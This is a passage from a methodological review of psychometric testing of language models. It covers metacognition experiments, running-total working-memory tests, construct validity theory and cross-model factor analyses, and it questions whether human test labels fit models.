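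Training can improve yes-or-no reports considerably. Park and colleagues rewarded models both for answering correctly and for correctly reporting whether they knew the answer. The type-2 d′ of Qwen2.5 3B, a small model, rose from 0.29 to 1.02, slightly above the three large commercial models in the table. The researchers also taught models invented facts before this training, and the training made the models better at recognising which of these facts they knew. Knowing which trivia topics are generally hard could not easily explain that improvement. A low score before training may therefore be partly because the model has not learned to report a signal it already has.

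### Bets that follow the label

Betting is meant to reveal confidence that people can't or won't describe. In the human version of CogBattery's betting task, participants decide whether strings of letters follow hidden rules, then bet one or two sweets on each decision. People who bet more on their right answers than on their wrong ones must have some information about which answers are right, even if they say they are guessing.

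Of the 54 models, 37 placed the same bet every time. Twenty-nine of these always bet low and eight always bet high. Gemma 3 27B classified 86.7% of the strings correctly and still bet low on every one. A psychologist might take this as extreme caution, or as a sign that the model wasn't monitoring its own accuracy.

Hou and colleagues tested another explanation by relabelling the bets "A" and "B" and swapping which letter stood for the larger amount. Thirty of 51 models chose the same letter at least 90% of the time, whichever amount it stood for. Only seven reliably switched letters to keep betting the same amount. Of the 36 models in the rerun that had placed constant bets in the original test, 21 were among the 30 that stuck to one letter. For most of those 36, then, the constant bet reflected a preference for a label and is almost no evidence about caution or confidence.

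If Hou and colleagues had not swapped the labels, they could easily have interpreted a preference for a letter as an attitude to risk. The same check would be worth adding to the keep-or-withdraw format, where the wording may also affect the model's choice. "Withdraw" might suggest to a model that it has made a mistake, while "keep" sounds like the normal thing to do.

### Passing a question to a teammate

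Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tried to avoid relying on models' self-reports. In the Delegate Game, a model sees a difficult question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate, whose earlier results are in the prompt. The team's goal is to get as many questions right as possible. Ackerman had already given the models the same questions in an ordinary test, and could check whether they passed the teammate the ones they tended to get wrong.

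A model could choose which questions to pass on without any information about its own knowledge. If long chemistry questions are usually hard, for example, it could pass on those. Ackerman therefore controlled statistically for each question's subject, length and other visible clues. For some models, the controls also included the model's own guess about how many college-educated people would know the answer.

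Many models were still significantly more likely to pass a question on in the game if they had got it wrong in the ordinary test, but the relation was weak. The highest partial correlation for any model on any of the four question sets was about .3. For models that provided token probabilities, Ackerman also measured entropy, which is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when every option is equally likely. Entropy correlated with passing a question on at up to nearly .5. This result is more relevant to whether a model uses its internal signal of uncertainty, because a model can use that signal even if it predicts errors poorly.

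Visible clues often predicted the decisions at least as well as these measures did, and the models sometimes used the clues badly. Several models delegated questions with numerical answers more often, even though they were better than average at them. Response style also mattered: OpenAI's models were nearly always too reluctant to delegate, and some models hesitated even when the teammate had a perfect record. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet ever made the team do better than its stronger member would have done alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two question sets.

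Ackerman's other test, the Second Chance Game, asks whether a model can anticipate what it would say. The model sees a question from the earlier test and a message saying that its answer was wrong and that it should choose a different one. The prompt doesn't show the earlier answer, so the model has to work out what it would have said and avoid it. Some answers change whenever the prompt changes, so Ackerman compared this with a neutral version, which said that the earlier response had been lost in transmission:

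normalised lift = (change rate − neutral change rate) / (1 − neutral change rate)

If a model changes 50% of its answers in the game and 20% under the neutral wording, its lift is 0.30/0.80, or 0.375. A model that always avoided its earlier answer in the game would have a lift of 1.

Many models had a positive lift, but they could have achieved it by choosing at random, choosing implausible options or answering more erratically. Ackerman looked for signs of each strategy and found that, on both multiple-choice question sets, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had results that none of these strategies could explain. When these models changed an answer, they tended to switch to what had been their second choice.

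Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. Guessing at random among four options, which requires no knowledge of the original answer, would change 75% of answers, and all the models were well below that. They were more likely to change answers they had been unsure of. The instruction may make the leading option somewhat less likely, which would change the answer only when another option is close behind. A model could do this without separately predicting what it would have said. The game doesn't test for a correctness signal, because the model is told in the prompt that it was wrong.

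### From confidence to action

The strongest behavioural evidence that models use a correctness signal comes from measuring a model's confidence first and then letting it decline to answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o 1,000 questions with four options each and recorded its confidence from the token probabilities. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, not to answer, which GPT-4o chose 56.6% of the time. Its earlier confidence predicted these choices far better than the question's difficulty, its subject matter or how easily a search system could find relevant information.

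GPT-4o was right on 63.7% of the questions when it had to answer them all. When it could choose, it skipped more than half of them and was right on 69.1% of the rest, a gain of 5.4 points. So a model can use its confidence consistently even if that confidence is not a very good guide to which questions to skip.

Kumaran and colleagues also told models to answer only if their confidence was above a given threshold. GPT-4o declined more questions as the threshold rose, but it didn't apply the threshold literally. At a threshold of about 46%, it was as likely to decline as to answer when its measured confidence was 80%. With the same prompt, Gemma 3 27B declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 rewordings, and many of them worked. If they had stopped at the first prompt, Gemma would have looked much like one of Cacioli's models with blanket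 confidence.

A sceptic could say that declining is just a fifth answer, which wins whenever none of the other four is strong. No part of the model would need to assess the answer. Kumaran and colleagues found evidence against the simplest version of this account. In all four models they analysed, stated confidence helped predict which questions the model would decline, even after they took token-based confidence into account. It did so despite being a worse guide to whether the answer was right. They regard this as consistent with a separate self-evaluation but not proof of one. (They also altered confidence signals inside Gemma 3 27B, which is a more direct kind of test.)

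Servajean and Servajean tested control differently, by warning models that one of the two possible answers carried a high risk. All three models generally became more reluctant to give the risky answer, and GPT-5 did so on every task. A model that did this by switching some answers at random would get worse at telling the two kinds of sentence apart. In 23 of 27 comparisons, the warning did not clearly have this effect, which suggests that the models mostly changed the answers for which the evidence was weakest. Servajean and Servajean make no claim about whether this is genuine self-monitoring, but argue that what matters for managing risk is whether the confidence ratings and decisions are reliable.

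In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked nine models for their confidence before and after solving each problem. Both ratings predicted whether the answer was right, but the models did not consistently write more or less reasoning when they were less confident. These results are compatible with those of Kumaran and colleagues, although the conclusions sound opposed, because the studies looked at different actions. Kumaran and colleagues gave models an explicit way to decline, whereas Cao and colleagues looked for a spontaneous change in effort. Reasoning length is also a rough measure of effort, since a model may be unsure because it has no other approach to try.

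Cao and colleagues then built an external program that acts on the ratings. It prompts Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate its confidence in an answer, then uses a rule fitted to 100 other problems to either accept the answer or have the model try again. The model then chooses among its attempts. Accuracy on 1,859 questions in science, programming and visual reasoning rose from 48.3% to 56.9%.

The model's reports were clearly useful, but the program, not the model, acted on them. Some of the gain also came from having several attempts. When the researchers generated four attempts for every question and combined them without using confidence, accuracy reached 53.7%. The program scored 3.2 points higher with a little over half the computation. That 3.2-point difference is a fairer estimate of what the confidence ratings contributed than the full gain of 8.6 points.

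## Why a score does not identify the process behind it

Researchers who report a language model's "working memory" score usually rely, often without spelling it out, on an argument like this:

1. Among people, scores on this task measure working memory.
2. A language model did the task and got a score.
3. So the score measures the model's working memory.

The evidence that complex span tests measure working memory capacity, such as the finding that scores predict reading comprehension, comes from comparing people with one another. People have similar brains and do the task in broadly similar ways, so this evidence gives us good reason to think that someone who recalls more letters has more working memory capacity. It gives us little reason to think the same of a language model, which may do the task quite differently.

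The argument needs at least two more premises: that the model has something that can properly be called "working memory", and that differences in it produce the differences in scores. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, draws these conditions from Denny Borsboom and colleagues, who argued in 2004 that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and changes in it cause changes in the scores. The first condition may fail even if a model agrees that it worries about the future, because, as Lin points out, human anxiety presupposes things like a persistent self, which nobody has established in a language model. The second fails when a clinical thermometer is put in boiling water. The water has a temperature, but we learn little about it from the reading, which stays at the top of the thermometer's scale.

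### Two programs with the same answers

Hou and colleagues give an example in the first version of their running-total work in which Alice starts with 10 points, gains 5, loses 3, gains 7 and ends with 19. Two very simple programs could give the correct total.

One program stores a single number for Alice's score. It starts with 10, replaces it with 15, then 12, then 19 as it reads the updates, and reports that number when someone asks. The other program keeps the list of updates and works out 10 + 5 − 3 + 7 only when someone asks for her score.

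The programs will agree on every list, because adding the updates one at a time gives the same total as adding them all at the end. Testing them on more items or longer lists therefore won't tell them apart. Longer lists won't help even if the programs make mistakes. If each has a 2% chance of getting any one addition wrong, the accuracy of both falls to roughly 82% for 10 updates and 67% for 20, although only one keeps a running total. Hou and colleagues explain that a model that tracks each update will get the Alice item right, while one that guesses or performs only the last operation will fail, but they don't mention a model that adds up the list at the end.

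Other changes to the test would separate the two programs:

| Change to the test | Program that stores a total | Program that keeps the list |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the list, then ask for the score | Answers 19 | Cannot answer |
| Change the first gain from 5 to 8 after the program has read it, then ask | Answers 19 | Answers 22 |
| Ask unexpectedly how many points Alice gained in all | Cannot answer | Answers 12 |
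| Measure the time between question and answer | Same for any list | Longer for longer lists |
| Ask for the score after every update, and look at what follows a mistake | The mistake carries over into later answers | Later answers can be right again |

Some of these checks work poorly on a language model. The model keeps no record of its own between turns, so deleting the list from the prompt also removes any total the model worked out while reading it, and a failure would not show which method it had been using. The last check is more promising. Researchers could ask for the score after two updates, after three and so on, using separate conversations so that the model couldn't copy its earlier answers. If the model's answer was off by one after the second update and still off by one after the third and fourth, that would be some evidence of a stored total, although a model that misread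 the second update every time would produce the same pattern.

Behaviour can therefore tell us something about process, even when an accuracy score doesn't. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, where they argue against drawing too sharp a contrast between "behavioural" and "mechanistic" methods. They recommend looking for unexpected behaviour in unusual cases, patterns of breakdown and other "signatures" of particular algorithms. A real model might not match either program. For example, it could add up the gains and losses separately, or use one method for short lists and another for long ones.

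### A label as shorthand

Hou and colleagues similarly criticize other people's tests. They warn against the "Completion Fallacy", which is inferring that a model has the underlying ability because it succeeds on a task, when quite different processes could have produced the same result. The warning also applies to their own test, which counts correct final answers too.

They partly address this in an appendix, where they describe labels like "working memory" and "metacognition" as "operational shorthand for specific behavioral probes", not claims about mechanisms inside the model. Their working memory label means that accuracy falls as the number of updates grows, not that the model has a working memory buffer. One of their metacognition labels refers only to how accurately a model predicts its own errors on 20 items. They justify the labels by saying that they adapted the tests from validated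 human ones and that the labels organise an otherwise unstructured collection.

The disclaimer is clear, but the appeal to validated human tests is inconsistent with it. If "working memory" just means accuracy on this task, the label needs no validation. A model that gets 12 out of 20 items right has an accuracy of 60%, whatever the task measures in people. Validation matters if the score is supposed to show more than accuracy, which the disclaimer denies.

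A test that is valid for one kind of respondent may not be valid for another. Lin follows the professional standards for psychological testing, which treat validity as an argument for a particular interpretation of scores, not as a property of the test. An English vocabulary test might reasonably measure verbal ability among native speakers, but among people learning English it would mostly measure how much English they had studied. The running-total test changes the task as well as the respondent, and it resembles memory updating tasks more than the complex span tasks that Hou and colleagues cite as its model.

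In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) criticised "wishful mnemonics", names like UNDERSTAND that programmers give to part of a program before anyone has shown that it understands anything. To check whether such a name implies more than its definition supports, McDermott suggested giving the part a meaningless name, such as G0034, and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it performed some part of understanding.

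Renaming the running-total test "G0034" would not change the finding that accuracy falls with more updates, or the correlation with the agent tasks. But in another appendix, Hou and colleagues say that nearly all models do well when they write out their steps because writing "bypasses the working-memory bottleneck" that the test is meant to measure. If "working memory" only means accuracy on G0034, this amounts to little more than saying that writing out the steps improves accuracy on G0034. It explains the improvement only if there is a real bottleneck inside the model, which Hou and colleagues say in their disclaimer they aren't claiming.

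The same paper also says that the test is unlikely to measure mainly working memory capacity. The evidence is that most models do well with one update (about 96% for 13 of the 15 models) and badly with seven (about 15%). That is good evidence against poor arithmetic as the main cause, but a limited working memory would produce the same pattern. Although the paper gives "working memory" its own definition, it uses the term for a task score, for a bottleneck and for something the test probably doesn't mainly measure.

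The labels do help to organise the tests, but plainer names such as "state tracking" and "error prediction" would organise them just as well.

### From operations to constructs

In 1927, the physicist Percy Bridgman argued that a scientific concept means nothing more than the set of operations we use to measure it. Taken strictly, this makes length measured with a ruler and length measured with light two different concepts, even when the measurements match.

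If tests were defined strictly by the operations they involve, there would be little reason to give human and model tests the same name. Recalling letters that have left the screen and copying letters that are still in the prompt are different operations, so they would need different names. Psychologists use the term "jingle fallacy", which goes back to Edward Thorndike in 1904, for the assumption that two things are the same because they share a name.

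MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948), in *On a Distinction Between Hypothetical Constructs and Intervening Variables*, noticed that psychologists were using theoretical terms in two ways without distinguishing them. Some terms, called intervening variables, just summarise a relation between observations. In their example from physics, to say that a wire has a certain electrical resistance is to say how much current will flow at a given voltage. Other terms, called hypothetical constructs, refer to something that is supposed to exist, such as an electron. Observations support physicists' claims about electrons, but the claims go beyond the observations. MacCorquodale and Meehl call this extra content "surplus meaning", a phrase they take from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach.

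Surplus meaning makes a claim easier to get wrong. If the law relating voltage to current holds, the corresponding claim about resistance is true. By contrast, the theory that a gas consists of tiny moving particles implies that the gas's pressure times its volume is constant at a fixed temperature, but this law doesn't imply that there are any particles. Someone could confirm the law in every experiment and still be wrong about what a gas is made of.

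The same distinction applies to K_crit, the number of updates at which a model's accuracy has halved on the curve that Hou and colleagues fitted in the second version of their paper. Where the curve fits, K_crit exists in the same undemanding sense as resistance. Calling it the model's working memory capacity, in the sense of something inside the model that fills up, is a further claim that could be false even if the curve fitted perfectly. The two programs that tracked Alice's score would have identical curves, but neither contains anything that fills up after a certain number of updates.

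MacCorquodale and Meehl thought hypothetical constructs had been fruitful in physics and could be in psychology. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, set out how psychologists could support claims about such constructs. In their main example, scores on a test correlate at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. Psychologists can report this correlation as it stands, but they need more evidence to claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety, because it might instead measure academic ambition. If the scores also correlate with how tense other students think the test-taker is (.45) and with an established anxiety scale (.68), but hardly at all with career aims, the case for anxiety becomes much stronger.

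This evidence comes from people, and Cronbach and Meehl define a construct as "some postulated attribute of people". To make the same case for a language model, researchers would have to look for a similar pattern among models. Borsboom and colleagues hold that correlations cannot establish that an attribute exists, so on their view even that pattern would not be enough. Suppose someone proposed the running-total test as a measure of how reliably a program updates a stored total. That interpretation could be valid for the program that stores a total, but it would make no sense for the one that keeps the list, even if both had the same scores and the same correlations with other tests.

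### The case for using human terms anyway

People have used the word "memory" for computers for decades without implying that computers have neurons. Many philosophers think mental terms work in much the same way. Hilary Putnam, who introduced this view (functionalism) into the philosophy of mind in 1960, held that a mental state is defined by how it relates to inputs, outputs and other mental states. The same state could then occur in systems made of very different materials, which philosophers call multiple realizability. If working memory is whatever holds information briefly while a system uses it, a language model could have working memory.

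Functionalism supports using the term but not inferring working memory from a score. If many kinds of system can produce the same behaviour, we can't tell from the behaviour which kind produced it. Putnam's definition also includes relations to other internal states, and the two programs differ in those relations. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) criticise AI researchers who treat matching inputs and outputs as enough, and call the step from human-level performance to human-like mechanisms the "ascription fallacy".

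Their main target is Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on more than ten million decisions from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well, and its developers see it as a candidate for a unified theory of human cognition. Da Pelo and colleagues gave information about the structure of one decision task to other language models without this training. These models fitted people's behaviour about as well as Centaur did, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. A good fit therefore doesn't show that Centaur works the way people do.

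Da Pelo and colleagues compare AI systems to aeroplanes, which cannot explain how birds fly because they fly by different means. Just as aeroplanes still fly, a model could have a working memory of its own even if it does not explain human working memory.

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue that a model can have an ability even if it works differently from a person. They call the opposite assumption "mechanistic chauvinism". Suppose a model learns a general method of addition that differs from the one people use. Millière and Rathkopf would say that it can add. A model that had only memorised a huge table of sums could not, because it would fail on sums outside the table. They therefore judge an ability by how general and flexible the model's method is. They also argue that building human biology into the definition of an ability would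 rule out every model before we looked at any evidence.

By this standard, both of our programs are fully competent at running totals. It would be chauvinism to say that the one that adds up the list cannot really keep score. But only one of them holds and updates a total, so competence doesn't imply that process. The list-keeping program is a counterexample to a label if the label means holding and updating a total, but not if it means only the ability to give the right total.

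Millière and Rathkopf also object that researchers readily doubt a model's good scores but seldom its bad ones. In one study, people outperformed language models on grammar in sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. A model can also have a good method that something else inside it disrupts. Small networks trained on a type of addition sometimes learn a general method but still get new sums wrong for a while, because answers they memorised earlier interfere. A low score is therefore no better than a high one at identifying a process. Millière and Rathkopf want researchers to combine careful behavioural tests with studies of models' internal workings.

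Human terms also help people predict things nobody has tested. Cronbach and Meehl note that counsellors often have to predict how someone will behave in an unfamiliar situation. Knowing only that a test correlates with sweaty palms doesn't help much with that, but knowing about anxiety may. A neutral name like G0034 would remove any true expectations about language models along with the false ones.

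Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a human term makes good predictions about models. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas, one of which was deciding whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease. They asked about each case in 16 ways. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They then inferred a single number for each case, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict replies they had held back. For a yes-or-no decision, the formula was

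ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × ln(z / (1 − z))

where z is the degree of belief, p is the probability that the model chooses "yes", and a and b are constants for that prompt. The formula is deliberately simple, because a flexible enough formula could fit almost any behaviour with one number.

For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the replies correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also worked well for the most capable models in an area that the researchers had not used to fit the formula. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. Smolin and Wilder conclude that "belief" is a useful term for predicting what capable models do in settings like these, but leave open what a belief really is. Their degree of belief is close to what MacCorquodale and Meehl called an intervening variable, and it can be useful without showing how a model arrives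 at its replies.

The label "working memory" would need a comparable record with models, because it carries many expectations from research on people and not all of them transfer. For example, Gong trained tiny two-layer networks only on n-back, and they performed almost perfectly. A person with such a score would probably also reason well, but these networks could not even attempt a reasoning test. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) argues that a model may represent something without having all the abilities, such as learning and retention, that we might associate with representing it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "knowing-doing gap" even between closely related abilities, in which what models say in text sometimes matches poorly with what they do as agents.

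### More evidence for stronger claims

Lin proposes asking for more evidence as claims become more ambitious. The framework combines two kinds of validity, one concerning what a score means and the other what an experiment shows about cause and effect. Studies of models often need both. If accuracy falls when a researcher adds more updates, a well-controlled experiment can show that the updates caused the drop. To say that they overloaded the model's working memory, the researcher also has to show that accuracy measures working memory.

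Lin distinguishes four uses of language models in psychology. The examples here apply them to running totals:

| Use | Example of a claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Research tool | "The model can add up the scores in our game records" | Accuracy on that job, including when the prompt changes |
| Describing a model's behaviour | "The model has a poor working memory" | Reliable scores, evidence that they measure the construct, and controls on the test conditions |
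| Simulating people | "The model makes the same mistakes as people" | All of that, plus a match with human data that survives changes in format |
| Explaining human thought | "The model shows how people update their memories" | All of that, plus evidence that the model's internal processes tell us something about human ones |

Hou and colleagues' disclaimer limits their claims to the model's behaviour, but Lin would still want them to have evidence about the construct before using a psychological label. They could instead report that accuracy falls as the number of updates grows.

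In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) focus on the most ambitious use, which is explaining human thought. They ask researchers to state a "linking hypothesis", which specifies which features of a model's output correspond to which features of human behaviour. For instance, a researcher might assume that longer written reasoning corresponds to greater mental effort, or that people take longer to read words to which the model assigns a lower probability. The choice can determine whether a model looks human. Shah and colleagues also say that a match between one model and people shows, at most, that one is possible. To find out which features of the model matter, researchers have to compare it with other models, or with altered versions of itself, and see when the match disappears.

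Lin sometimes goes further than the evidence allows. He says models produce psychological-sounding text by "statistical pattern matching" instead of by the processes that define the human construct, and lists next-token prediction as a threat to validity for this reason. But next-token prediction describes what a model outputs and what most of its training rewards, not how the model works out the next token. When the next token is Alice's score, a model could predict it by keeping a running total, by adding up the list or in some other way. Lin has better reason to ask for evidence about the process than to assume what it will show.

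For the longer term, Lin recommends developing "computational analogs" of human constructs, which would keep a construct's role in a theory without assuming a human mechanism. An analogue of introspection, for example, would be an ability to monitor, control and accurately report the model's own internal activity. This is close to what Millière and Rathkopf want, and it gives researchers a specific ability to test. Lin's analogue of anxiety is less convincing. It consists of negative language, signs of uncertainty and hesitant responses, all of which a model could produce by imitating an anxious writer. How to tell a real analogue from a new name for patterns in text is one of the open problems Lin lists. For working memory, a reasonable candidate would be an intermediate result that the model computes, keeps available and uses in a later step. The program that stores Alice's total has such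 a result as it reads, while the program that keeps the list computes one only when someone asks for the score.

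## Whether tests with the same label measure the same thing

If digit span, operation span and n-back all measure a language model's working memory, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others. Scores on the three tests should also correlate more strongly with one another than with scores on attention tests. Psychologists look for these two patterns, called convergent and discriminant evidence, when they validate human tests, and researchers can look for them across models. The case for a shared label is weak if the patterns are missing, but even tests that show them could still rely on different processes.

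### Two tests that disagree in people

Human working memory tests don't agree very well either. In *Which “working memory” are we talking about?* (Burgoyne, Frank and Macnamara, 2024), 1,272 adults took three complex span tests and two 3-back tests. The complex span tests correlated with one another at .43 on average, and the two 3-back tests correlated at .71. The average correlation between a complex span test and a 3-back test was only .25.

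A statistical model that removed the noise specific to each test raised this last figure to .45, so the two kinds of test shared about 20% of their variation. Both were more closely related to fluid intelligence (.66 for complex span and .74 for n-back) than to each other. The researchers suggest that complex span mainly tests whether people can remember items despite distraction, while n-back also tests whether they can discard items they no longer need. They advise against using the two interchangeably.

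Wilhelm and colleagues cite a study that found a near-perfect correlation between complex span and updating tasks. The study had only 96 participants, and Burgoyne and colleagues point out that the correlation was largely due to a single test. A meta-analysis of 20 studies found an average correlation of .20 between complex span and n-back. A modest correlation between these tests in language models would therefore not be unusual.

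### How noise hides a correlation

Two tests of the same ability can also correlate weakly because one of them is unreliable, meaning that it doesn't rank people consistently. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, point out that experimenters use the word differently, calling the Stroop effect reliable because nearly everyone shows it. An effect that is about the same size in everyone is ideal for an experiment but nearly useless for ranking people.

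Hedge and colleagues tested students twice, three weeks apart. In their first study, response times on easy flanker trials had a reliability of .74. The slowdown caused by conflicting symbols had a reliability of only .40, even though its measurement error was smaller (15 milliseconds against 24). The students differed so little in this slowdown that a small error could change their ranking. However, *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes redesigned conflict tasks that measure individual differences reliably in under 100 trials.

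Unreliability weakens correlations in a predictable way:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Suppose two abilities correlate at .5, and the tests of them have reliabilities of .5 and .6. The observed correlation will be about .5 × √.30, or .27. A researcher who did not correct for the tests' unreliability would conclude that the abilities share about 7% of their variation, when they share 25%.

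Researchers can also use the formula in reverse to estimate the true correlation. In the data from Hedge and colleagues, this correction raised the correlation between two tests of stopping a response from .52 to .90. Such corrected values are rough because the reliabilities used to calculate them are also estimates.

### A table of models and tests

To apply these methods to models, researchers make a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. They correlate every pair of columns and compare the pairs that share a label with the pairs that don't:

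grouping contrast = average correlation of same-label pairs − average correlation of different-label pairs

Hou and colleagues did this for CogBattery, their set of 13 tests and 54 models. They also had scores from 345 people who had taken the same five of the tests. Two of these five are working memory tests (digit span and n-back) and three are tests of cognitive control (Stroop, flanker and go/no-go), which gives four same-label pairs and six different-label pairs.

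Same-label tests agreed more closely than the others in people (grouping contrast .158) but not in models (−.022). However, the 95% interval for the difference between people and models runs from −.102 to .371. This includes zero, so the comparison doesn't establish that the labels fit models worse than they fit people. A comparison on three other tests gave different results depending on how the researchers scored one of them.

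Digit span and n-back, the only two working memory tests among the five, correlated at .317 in people and .076 in models. Noise can't explain the low figure for models, because the reliability of their scores was at least .972 on these tests, and correcting for unreliability would raise .076 to .078 at most. In models, digit span correlated more strongly with Stroop (.44) than with n-back, although digit span and Stroop have different labels.

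These reliabilities show that the models' scores were consistent across different parts of each test, but not that the scores would stay similar if the prompt changed. Hu and Lewis's experiments suggest that the n-back scores may also depend heavily on whether a model understood the task. If so, digit span and n-back measured different things in these models under this procedure, but the models might still have some memory ability that a better pair of tests would reveal.

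### The influence of size

Factor analysis looks for a small number of underlying dimensions that could explain all the correlations in such a table. In its simplest form, it treats each score as

score = loading × factor + error

where the loading is how strongly the test depends on the factor. With standardised scores and a single factor, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Tests with loadings of .8 and .7 should correlate at .56. If the real correlations don't fit this pattern, the researcher needs more factors.

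CogBattery used a related method, principal component analysis, and found one broad dimension that explained 39% of the variation in the models' scores. Models' positions on this dimension correlated at .80 with the logarithm of model size. A broad dimension isn't evidence against the labels by itself, since people who do well on one mental test also tend to do well on others. But models vary enormously in size, which can make unrelated tests look related.

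A similar problem would arise if a psychologist tested children aged 4 to 16. Vocabulary and running speed would correlate because older children do better at both, even though the two tests measure different things. When Hou and colleagues removed the effect of size from every test, the broad dimension's share fell from 39% to 27%. However, larger models may have better working memory, and this adjustment removes that difference too.

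Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tries to separate model size from ability without discarding either, using the scores of 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks. In an ordinary factor analysis, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared, and size explained about 47% of the differences between models on this factor. Kearns regards the factor as a stand-in for size. The paper's alternative is a "structured capabilities model", in which size influences several capabilities, the capabilities influence the scores, and each task has its own error.

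This model replaced the dominant factor with three substantial ones, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. But Kearns had also put the scores on a log-odds scale, and a version with only that change gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). The change of scale, rather than the inclusion of size, therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Kearns's model also predicted unseen tasks with a lower average error than an earlier method (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant. The approach is promising, but these results don't yet show that it has identified the capabilities behind the scores.

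Kearns also describes a study in which David Ilić and Gilles Gignac tried to explain the scores of 591 models using the abilities in a leading theory of human intelligence, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge. Those abilities did not fit the scores acceptably, but a version with one general factor and one that combined reading and writing with specialist knowledge did.

### Human labels against random groups

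Hou and colleagues found no reliable gain from using the labels to predict how a new model would perform. They set aside one family of models at a time and predicted its score on each test from the broad dimension in its other 12 scores. They then added the family's results on tests with the same label, such as digit span and operation span when predicting n-back. This reduced the prediction error by 3.0%, with an interval from −5.9% to 6.0%, which includes zero.

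They also compared the human labels with every other way of sorting the 13 tests into groups of the same sizes (three groups of three and two of two). Of the 600,600 possible groupings, 14.6% predicted the scores at least as well as the human labels. Sorting the tests by response format reduced the error by 4.6%, but that gain was not reliable either.

To check whether their method could detect a real effect, the researchers simulated scores with about as much grouping as they had found in people. In 97 of 100 simulations, no more than 5% of the random groupings did as well as the true one. For the models' actual scores, the figure was 14.6%, which is some evidence that these scores don't follow the labels as strongly as people's do. The interval for the gain in prediction was a much less sensitive measure, since it excluded zero in only 26 of the simulations.

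The labels may still be better than random groups. They did better than about 85% of the alternatives, and the study could easily have missed a small advantage. Hou and colleagues conclude only that the labels describe where the tests came from and are not established abilities of the models. They also caution that a study of 13 tests rewritten as text can't show that models lack these abilities.

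### What counts as a population of models

CogBattery's 54 models belong to only 23 families. Models in the same family usually have similar designs and training, so a second Qwen model adds less information than the first model from a new developer. Hou and colleagues account for this by resampling whole families when they calculate intervals, which is one reason the intervals are wide.

Statisticians have a rough formula for how much information related cases provide:

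effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of models, m is the average number in a family and r is how strongly scores correlate within a family. If r were .5, CogBattery's 54 models would count as about 32 independent ones. The roughly 4,400 models in Kearns's data come from a leaderboard with 64 distinct architectures. If each architecture were a family with the same r, the models would count as only about 130 independent ones. The formula assumes families of equal size and strictly applies to averages, so these figures only show the scale of the problem.

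It is also unclear what larger group such models represent. Kearns notes that companies may release only the models that do well in their own tests, and that the models in use change quickly. A correlation depends on which models a researcher includes. Adding very small models can raise it by increasing the differences in general ability. Testing only the strongest models can hide a relation that holds across a wider range.

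Some researchers collect many responses from each model instead of comparing models with one another. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Psychometrics* with four models and a survey about online shopping. In each run, they filled in a random answer to the first question, then had the model answer the rest in light of the earlier answers. They report that the responses generally met the usual standards for convergent and discriminant validity.

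If the random first answer is that product recommendations are easy to understand, a model that continues consistently will probably write that they are also easy to use. Across many runs, the answers will correlate because the model has learned which opinions go together. This correlation doesn't show that the survey measures an attribute on which models differ. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) notes that it is unclear whether to treat a model as an individual or as a population, and treats it as an individual.

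### Whether a test works alike for everyone

Comparing scores makes sense only if the test works in the same way for everyone who takes it. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, define it in terms of an equation for each item on a test:

item score = a + b × ability + noise

The constant a sets how easy the item is, and b sets how strongly the score depends on the ability. If a test is invariant, two groups with the same ability will have the same pattern of scores. Researchers check this by estimating a and b separately for each group and comparing the estimates. The n-back task could easily fail this check even when both groups are models, since some models perform the 1-back task when given 2-back instructions.

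The clearest evidence of this kind of failure comes from personality and attitude questionnaires. Many include pairs of opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", and people who agree with one usually disagree with the other. According to *GYROval* (2026), Meyer and colleagues gave 29 questionnaires to 56 models and found that scores on the two kinds of statement correlated at −.69 to −.82 in people but at +.61 to +.81 in models. Response bias, such as a tendency to agree with everything, accounted for 9% to 16% of the variation in people's answers and 81% to 90% of the variation in models' answers.

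Most cognitive tests have right answers, so a tendency to agree can't dominate their scores as completely as it can on tests without them. It can still affect scores when a model has to choose between "match" and "no match" or between keeping and withdrawing an answer. Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using human tests on AI systems and develop new ones. That goes further than the evidence requires, since a human test could turn out to measure something useful in models, but researchers would have to validate it again.

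### What result would count against the label

Cacioli reports a common measure of internal consistency, Cronbach's alpha, for the six groups of items in the Metacognitive Monitoring Battery. When all the groups have equal weight, alpha depends only on their number (k) and their average correlation (r):

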